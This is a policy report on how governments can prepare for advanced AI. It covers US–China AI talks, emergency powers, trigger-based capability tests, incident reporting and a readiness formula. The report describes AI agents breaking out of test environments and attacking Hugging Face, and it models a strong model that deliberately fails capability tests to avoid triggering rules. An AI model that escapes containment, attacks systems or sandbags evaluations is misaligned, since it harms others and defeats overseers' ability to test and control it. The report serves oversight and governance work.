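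The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, produced the only treaty in the table. Countries negotiated it without a disaster first, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and at the end of 2025 it still wasn't in force. It places few obligations on frontier developers. Governments may choose how to deal with private companies, and they don't have to apply the treaty to national security. Countries could sign it without giving up much, as they could with the easier treaties of the Cold War.

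The UN has made slow but consistent progress on AI. Governments agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, set their terms in August 2025, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 despite American objections. The panel can summarise evidence but can't recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Vienna Convention's research and meetings proved valuable once governments were willing to act, even though the convention didn't override them. The UN panel could do similar work even if, as Wilkinson and colleagues suspect, the UN can't override governments on technology. However, the panel has no procedure for adding binding limits.

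### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American government then changed, and on 24 September 2026 a Chinese official announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only within those negotiations, but more than two years after Geneva the two governments were again just starting to talk.

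On the same day, Trump said that China shared his wish to leave AI exactly where it was, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice) (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also describe a summit without a formal AI agreement in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and they want the two countries to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

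The channel imposes the kind of light duty that governments accepted after Chernobyl, but this time they accepted it before a disaster. The summer's incidents may have helped. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. A general improvement in relations between the two countries is at least as good an explanation, since Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and the AI talks had begun as part of the trade negotiations.

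A warning channel also needs staff and procedures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1986 nuclear convention, by contrast, specifies which accidents a country must report and what information it must send.

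Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an interview relayed by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump now thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but he said he and Xi hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. He also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

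The most specific result was an agreement between the two presidents, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but less precise. Bessent's descriptions in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) range from "any military decisions" to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second. Neither version includes a way to verify compliance, and an outsider can't easily tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch.

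Rivalry continued alongside the talks, much as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Naming an office at each end of the incident channel and sending a test message through it would improve readiness more than another joint statement would.

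## What can be prepared before a crisis?

The United States and China could quickly name the offices that will run their ends of the AI incident channel, and they don't need a crisis to do it. If governments build capacity over time but use it only after a shock, tasks like this are the main reason quiet years matter, because they determine what officials have ready when a policy window opens.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts, emergency powers, exercises, direct channels and better ways of getting information from companies. The table also includes draft laws and trigger-based rules, which take effect when a test shows that a model has a specified ability. Each lead time comes from one or two cases, so it is a rough guide.

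| Preparation | Example | Lead time | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law | US Treasury's bank rescue plan, 2008 | Months | AI changes and the definitions no longer fit |
| Treaty text | Amendment on refrigerant gases, 2016 | About 7 years from proposal to agreement | Negotiators move on, governments change their aims |
| Emergency power | US export controls | Years to create, hours to use | Courts narrow it |
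| Trigger-based rule | OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks | A year or more for a government | Models outgrow the test |
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 | 3 months from signature, almost 2 years from the first bill | New kinds of incident fall outside it |
| Crisis exercise | Britain's pandemic exercise, 2016 | Months | Staff leave and nobody fixes the faults |
| Direct channel | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | 10 weeks from agreement | One side stops answering |

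### Draft laws and treaties

American Treasury officials had drafted a short plan for rescuing banks months before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, and gabsherm credits it with setting the terms of the negotiation in Congress. The rescue law passed about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Officials had planned to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, but within weeks they were using the money to buy shares in the banks instead, which they could do because Congress had given them broad powers.

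Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building similar flexibility into treaty drafts. Governments would agree in advance on the scope, the main duties and how to check compliance, and leave other parts to be added or dropped to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible. Their example is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Several governments proposed an amendment in 2009, and all the protocol's members agreed on a version in 2016. No disaster prompted the agreement, so the case is good evidence that a draft saves time but little evidence of how drafts work in a crisis.

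Draft bills on AI go out of date quickly. A bill that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may, two years later, miss a smaller model that is just as capable.

Drafting a bill can also be easier than settling how it should work. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the two congressmen introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill is only 15 pages long (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*), and the idea was already in SB 1047 in 2024. But in October, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it unclear who should use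 such switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Years without a crisis are useful for settling these questions, which drafters in a hurry tend to leave open.

### Emergency powers

Officials can act the same day if the law already gives them the power they need. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, probably with an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

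Congress hadn't designed export controls for this purpose. When somebody abroad uses a model running on American servers, the software never leaves the country, so this may not count as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members doubted the existing law covered it. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks of the letter. Officials who rely on a power created for another purpose may lose it in court just when they need it again.

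Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a dedicated power for an independent agency, which would have 72 hours to check a specific claim of danger and could then impose temporary limits. The limits would lapse unless the agency issued a written finding within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow way around a model's filters might require only a fix and monitoring, while a serious capability with weak safeguards could lead to restricted access.

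Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking one claimed weakness against results from its own pre-release tests. That assumes a capable test team, and by Rasser's figures the American centre had about 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. Congress could create the power in one vote, but building the agency's ability to use it well would take much longer.

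### How a trigger-based rule works

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a threshold the company had set for dangerous hacking ability, according to Fortune (2026). Because of a promise it had made in advance, and without a new law, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

But OpenAI had written the threshold, judged whether the model met it and chosen the consequence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack in July had already shown that OpenAI's models were at the critical level. A government rule could give these decisions to someone with less to lose from a pause.

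Suppose a legislature adopts the following invented rule.

1. The capability is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
2. For the test, a government institute builds 20 copies of such networks and keeps them secret, so that developers can't train models on them. The model gets five attempts at each network, with its safety filters switched off.
3. The threshold is four networks. A network counts as breached if any of the five attempts succeeds.
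4. The head of the institute has three days to certify the result. The only question at this stage is whether the model breached four networks, so neither the cost to the developer nor the minister's opinion matters.
5. If it did, the developer may not release the model and must protect it against theft to a standard written into the rule. The developer can add safeguards and ask for a second test with them switched on. After 30 days the restrictions end unless the institute has published its reasons, and the developer can challenge those in court.

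The legislature has to choose the threshold carefully, because chance affects every test. The table compares a weak model with a 5% chance of breaching each network and a strong model with a 30% chance. The last column assumes the strong model suspects a test and deliberately fails on half of the networks it could have breached.

| Breaches needed to trigger the rule | Weak model triggers it | Strong model triggers it | Strong model that holds back triggers it |
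|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% | 82% |
| 4 | 2% | 89% | 35% |

With a threshold of four breaches, the rule almost never stops a harmless model, but it misses about one in nine strong models and most of those that hold back during testing. Lowering the threshold to two catches far more of these models but also needlessly stops a quarter of the weak ones. Legislators can choose the threshold more fairly before anyone knows whose model will reach it first. They also need to fund new test networks regularly, because hacking methods change and old tests leak.

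A trigger can work only for abilities that someone has thought to test. The American order of June 2026 focused on hacking. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside tests of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Reports, exercises and direct lines

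California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and large developers' summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53's reporting duty was less than seven months old when the attack on Hugging Face occurred, and it did not capture that attack or similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta.

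A duty to report smaller failures might have given the state weeks of notice. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents in May. The company admits in its technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that it missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

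Arnold and Llerena would therefore require short reports of unexpected or revealing incidents even when nobody is hurt, and let an agency revise the list of reportable incidents as AI changes. They would also cover unreleased models, since developers often use their most capable systems internally first. A spokesperson for the California office replied that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Too many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. Periodic summaries for less urgent cases, which Arnold and Llerena suggest, would reduce that problem.

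Reports are of little use if they stay in an office that can't act on them, and some state laws restrict how officials may share what companies tell them about their internal use of AI. Governments can also lose the people who study incidents. The US government dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks, during an investigation.

Exercises are cheaper, but they improve readiness only if someone has the job and the budget to fix the problems they reveal. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that officials rehearse an AI crisis, including how they would explain it to the public. In October 2016, British officials spent three days practising for a flu pandemic and concluded that their plans were inadequate for a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived just over three years later, the government still hadn't carried out many of the exercise's recommendations.

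Two rival governments can set up a direct channel within months. Moscow and Washington signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line was working on 30 August. Operators have tested it constantly since then, so they would soon notice a technical fault. It is harder to keep a channel open during a political dispute. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels with the United States after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and it didn't restore them for more than a year. Contacts between technical experts may survive such disputes better, because they don't imply that two leaders are on good terms. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest basing joint emergency teams in the network of AI safety institutes, starting with allied countries.

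### Would people recognise a warning?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a limited accident that alerts everyone before a worse one. One campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks this hope is callous, and also mistaken because people don't reliably draw the right lesson from a disaster.

The campaigner imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators trace the deaths to the AI, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether patients that ill should have been on the machines at all. On this view, an event works as a warning only for people who already understand how AI could go wrong, so campaigners should persuade people now and explain the danger in general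 terms, without relying on one predicted scenario.

This is a strong argument against waiting, but not against preparing. If hospitals had to report such deaths and investigators could get the system's records within days, the confusion would end sooner. Engineers can also learn from an accident even if the public misunderstands it, as they do from plane crashes. A small group of officials can change policy before most voters have formed an opinion, as happened after Mythos.

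A second difficulty is that a near miss does little harm, so people who already worry about AI see a narrow escape while sceptics see a bug that the company fixed. OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings of exactly the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they kept testing.

### The argument about the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the campaigner's claim because its cause was publicly known within a week. attacksurfaceai calls incidents in which AI is unambiguously at the centre "clean warning shots", and urges policymakers to treat the attack as a clear warning.

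People who follow AI safety disagreed about the attack's effect. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, thought it had greatly widened the range of policies that politicians could discuss, but warned that a similar opening after ChatGPT hadn't lasted. One person replied that the attack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another reported that Reddit users hated data centres but dismissed anyone who believed in the incident as a dupe of AI marketing. So people can dislike AI companies and still reject the evidence that their products are dangerous.

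Some sceptics also change what would convince them. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes older arguments that dangerous AI would need "magical" amounts of money and computing power. Companies later obtained both by ordinary means.

Polls don't show a clear jump in concern. In a September poll cited by Frazier, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey from summer 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks. The questions differed too much for the lower September figure to show a fall in support, but the 2025 survey does show that a large part of the public wanted a pause a year before the attack.

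*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The most persuasive argument for safety rules began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophes. Such small groups can't measure national opinion, but the result fits the campaigner's view that an incident persuades people when it confirms a worry they already have.

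Politicians reacted more visibly than the public. Besides Lieu and Moran, three legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all" and asked AI companies for a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two of the three, Wiener and Alex Bores, had written AI safety laws before the attack, so they already had a view about what it meant.

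### A crisis can help a bad plan

The Iraq war shows a danger of ready-made plans. From the late 1990s, the Project for the New American Century, an American think tank, campaigned to remove Saddam Hussein from power. George W. Bush promised a "humble" foreign policy in his 2000 campaign, and at first the think tank's allies were only one of several factions in his government. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they made the faction's general argument, that hostile states might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, seem much more convincing. The United States invaded in March 2003, found no stockpiles of such weapons and made the occupation harder by dissolving the Iraqi army.

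People who apply this history to AI conclude that the response to an AI disaster may go far beyond the disaster itself, and may put into power a faction whose plan only loosely fits the event. For example, a country attacked with AI-designed malware might decide to build military AI faster. Good plans can also be passed over, as when the Pentagon mostly ignored a large State Department project on how to govern Iraq after Saddam.

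The comparison suggests that preparation matters, but not that the best-prepared people will be right. One protection against bad proposals is to publish drafts in calm periods, when opponents can look for faults without being called disloyal. Another is to require evidence before officials may use a power and to make the power expire. Expiry dates alone are weak protection. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which drew on earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked support. It set several of the powers to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of them permanent.

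### What if the first disaster is the worst?

All of this may be too late if a catastrophe comes without a smaller event before it. An early argument in AI safety was that a very capable system would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed at something harmful, so its first visible failure would be catastrophic. Others now think smaller failures are more likely to come first. Companies replace their models every few months, and the models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something harmful before it was competent enough to succeed. The incidents of 2026 fit the second view, but they don't rule out the first for more capable systems.

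A government that takes the possibility seriously should spend less on plans for the aftermath and more on measures that don't depend on a public event. A treaty drafted in advance would not help without such an event, but the trigger-based rule would apply even to a model that had never harmed anyone, and reports on internal use could alert officials before a release.

### What needs political will?

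Ministers can order a crisis exercise, name the people who answer a hotline, pay for test networks and have lawyers draft a bill, all without persuading the public that anything is wrong. These measures cost little and leave few people worse off. The main obstacle is that nobody gets much credit for such work, so an official needs to be given the job of keeping it up to date.

Compulsory reporting, the power to stop a release and binding treaty limits all place burdens on someone who will resist them. Such measures can sometimes be adopted without a disaster. California adopted its reporting requirement before any comparable incident, though only after Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill.

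The work on a trigger-based rule can be split between the two groups. An institute with access to the models could use its existing budget to build the test, run it on each new model and publish the results. The legislature would then have to vote only on what happens to a model that reaches the threshold, and its members would already know how often recent models had come close.

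## How much readiness would one more year buy?

An institute that builds its tests before the legislature votes has less to do afterwards, so the law can start working sooner. A later arrival of advanced AI would also give officials more time to finish. A simple calculation with invented numbers can compare these two benefits. It illustrates what matters and when, but it isn't a forecast.

### A formula for readiness

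Suppose a government has nothing in place today and advanced AI will arrive in T years. Nothing can be ready until the lead time, L years, has passed. After that, shocks push an unready government into readiness at a rate of h a year. If h is 0.3, the average wait is a little over three years. The chance of being ready when advanced AI arrives is then

1 − exp(−h(T − L))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If T is less than L, the chance is zero. The formula also fits a government that starts work only when a shock comes, because it will be ready in time only if the shock comes at least L years before advanced AI does.

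With a lead time of two years, the benefit of one more year depends on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive. Delaying arrival from year 1 to year 2 doesn't raise the chance of readiness, because officials still couldn't have finished preparing. Delaying it from year 2 to year 3 raises the chance by 26 percentage points. The gain falls to about 11 points from year 5 to year 6 and about 2 points from year 10 to year 11, when most governments that were going to act have done so.

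Only the difference between T and L matters, so cutting the lead time by a year helps as much as delaying advanced AI by a year. A government can do much of that cutting by itself, whereas delaying advanced AI would probably require several companies and at least two rival countries to cooperate.

Governments can also lose readiness, as the United States did when Trump revoked the reporting order. Suppose this happens to a ready government at a rate r of 0.1 a year, or once a decade on average. The chance becomes

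h/(h + r) × (1 − exp(−(h + r)(T − L)))

and it can never exceed h/(h + r), which is 75%. To see why, imagine 100 governments, 75 of them ready. At these rates, 7.5 a year lose their readiness (0.1 × 75) and 7.5 gain it (0.3 × 25), so the total stays at 75 however long they wait.

| Years until advanced AI | Lead time 2 years | Lead time 6 months | Lead time 2 years, with reversals | Lead time 6 months, with reversals |
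|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 53% | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 59% | 74% | 52% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 94% | 72% | 73% |

The most useful measure depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. With reversals included, cutting the lead time from two years to six months adds 23 points if advanced AI is three years away, but only about 1 point if it is ten years away. Halving the rate of reversals adds less than 1 point at three years and about 9 at ten. A government should therefore concentrate on drafts, tests and rehearsals if it expects advanced AI soon, and on putting its institutions into statute and protecting their budgets if it expects advanced AI late.

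### What the calculation leaves out

The rate h is lower than the rate of shocks because many shocks don't lead to readiness. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders calling for a strong response to the summer's AI incidents, including binding federal standards. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If two shocks occur each year and 15% of them lead to readiness, h is 0.3. Good preparation may raise that 15% as well as shorten the lead time, in which case the table understates the value of preparation.

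Nobody knows the value of h, which makes a long wait less reassuring. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but with a two-year lead time and no reversals, the chance of readiness after ten years falls from 91% to 77%. It falls because extra years add little for governments that would respond to almost any shock, while ten years isn't enough for those that would hardly respond at all.

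The calculation also treats a government as either ready or not, but a single shock might produce only some of the five parts of readiness.

The most serious omission is that the demands on governments keep rising. One way to include this is to count outdated measures as lost readiness. If measures go out of date at a rate of 0.1 a year, on top of those lost to political reversals, the ceiling falls from 75% to 60%. If AI then improves twice as fast and measures go out of date twice as fast, it falls to 50%.

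A doubling of that kind may already have happened at Anthropic. In autumn 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

### A stall or slower progress?

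Extra years could come about in several ways. In the scenario where AI research is automated by 2035, Forethought allows for either a brief "AI winter", after today's methods reach their limits, or steady but slower progress. Advanced AI would arrive at the same date in both cases, but governments would have very different experiences before then, because capability shocks come from AI progress and would be rarer during an AI winter.

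Suppose advanced AI is five years away at today's pace, and something delays it by five years. The lead time is two years, and the rates are the same as before except where the table gives a different one.

| How advanced AI arrives | Chance of readiness, no reversals | Chance of readiness, with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years, at today's pace | 59% | 52% |
| In 10 years, after a five-year stall halfway | 59% | 50% |
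| In 10 years, at half the pace, with half as many shocks a year | 70% | 52% |
| In 10 years, with shocks as frequent as today | 91% | 72% |

A stall adds no readiness here because no shocks occur during it. If reversals are possible, governments even lose a little of the readiness they had. The 91% in the last row holds only if shocks keep coming at today's rate while AI advances half as fast. Anyone who expects a late arrival to leave governments well prepared needs a reason to believe either that shocks would keep coming at that rate despite slower progress, or that governments learn without them.

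The row for slower progress gives too low a chance if governments handle widely spaced shocks better. If a legislature's laws take 18 months to start working and a new kind of shock comes every six months, its response to the first shock takes effect just as the fourth arrives. With shocks two years apart, each response has been working for six months before the next shock. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face came only about three months after Mythos, and the order written after Mythos did nothing to prevent the attack. If the wider spacing let governments turn 1.5 times as many of their shocks into readiness, the chance with reversals would rise from 52% to 64%.

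A stall might also be less quiet than the calculation assumes, because companies and criminals would keep finding new uses for existing AI, and some of those uses would cause accidents. Testers would benefit because their methods wouldn't go out of date every few months, and laws with start dates already set would take effect. But AI hasn't stalled since governments began regulating frontier models, so there is no direct evidence of what officials would do. The closest comparison is the years before ChatGPT, and at the end of them American legislators had little they could have enacted.

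A government that can order a slowdown already has some of the legal authority that readiness requires. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. A voluntary pause by companies would not give officials that authority, and might leave them with quiet years much like those of a stall.

### Forecasts and lead times

Some forecasts leave governments less time than they would need for a single law. Lifland and colleagues work with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026 they all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts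 at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is closer to this report's definition of advanced AI.

The forecasters checked their view with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that could replace those researchers. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their most important piece of evidence was METR's estimate for one company.

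By comparison, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, after every date in the extrapolations. For them to take effect by the end of 2027, Congress would have had to pass the act by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Even passage in March 2027 looks optimistic. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents only an outline, and one sponsor was still asking experts for help with the text on 19 November.

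The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, so that part of the act would be in time. But the act's evaluators would not yet have started work inside the companies, so the secretary would depend on the small federal testing centre or on the developers themselves for evidence of danger.

Voluntary promises have much shorter lead times. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January, three to four months after signing. The companies can still back out, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

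These delays look minor next to longer forecasts. One expert mentioned at the start expects remote work to be fully automated in about twenty years, around 2046. Forethought's dates of 2035 and 2045 are scenarios without probabilities, but they are useful for comparison. The table counts from December 2026 and includes reversals.

| Advanced AI arrives | Latest passage of a law that takes 18 months to start | Chance of readiness, lead time 2 years | Chance of readiness, lead time 6 months |
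|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | June 2026 | 0% | 14% |
| Mid-2028 | December 2026 | 0% | 25% |
| End of 2035 | June 2034 | 70% | 72% |
| End of 2045 | June 2044 | 75% | 75% |

The zeros apply to a government that starts with nothing. The EU's powers over frontier models are already in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the short forecasts are right, governments will have to rely mostly on laws they have already passed, emergency powers and whatever companies agree to.

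Forecasts can also change faster than laws. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected progress to slow somewhat further, leaving aside AI's own help with research. About two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast moved by more than a year in three months, while the EU took eight months to postpone a duty.

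Because the date is so uncertain, planning for the average date is a mistake. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in ten. With a two-year lead time and no reversals, the chance of readiness is 26% if it arrives in three years and 91% if it arrives in ten, which averages to 58%. An official who planned for the average date, six and a half years away, would calculate 74%. That figure is too high because the early arrival lowers the chance by more (48 points) than the late arrival raises it (17 points).

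### Could AI shorten the lead time?

If AI makes the problem more urgent, it might also help officials work faster. The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where the government built a tool called Consult to sort the public's replies to consultations. According to *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the tool was first used in 2025 on a Scottish Government consultation, and ministers hoped it would eventually save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis.

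Consult later sorted more than 50,000 replies into themes in two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that the tool's results matched those of expert groups 83% of the time, compared with only 55% between the groups themselves. This suggests that officials lose little quality by using the tool, although agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

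The tool itself takes time to roll out. In July 2026, more teams wanted it than the government could serve, so officials set up a waiting list. *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for offering it across government, about two years after its first live use, even though the software threatens nobody's income and needs no new law.

The US Transportation Department had a more ambitious plan. It would use Google's Gemini to write regulations, ProPublica reported in January 2026. The department's general counsel wanted to turn an idea into a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but apparently lacked the legal text itself.

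AI models have improved a great deal since that demonstration, so missing text is probably the easier problem to solve. American law also requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and a court can strike down a rule whose reasons don't hold up. If that happens, drafting the rule in minutes hasn't shortened the agency's lead time. Somebody therefore has to check the draft, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

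Writing also accounts for only part of the time needed to make a rule. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, of which officials spend three drafting, three analysing comments and 18 gathering evidence, negotiating and waiting for compulsory deadlines to pass. If AI made the drafting and analysis ten times as fast, the rule would still take almost 19 months. In the formula without reversals, that raises the chance of readiness at year three from 26% to 35%, which is useful but far less than the 53% that a six-month lead time would give. Some delays also have nothing to do with paperwork, such as the five years that Copeland's drug bill spent in Congress.

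AI can also speed up repeal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind, and ProPublica describes a leaked government presentation that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Suppose such tools halved the lead time to one year but doubled the rate of reversals to 0.2. The chance of readiness would rise from 25% to 38% if advanced AI arrived in three years, but fall from 72% to 59% if it arrived in ten.
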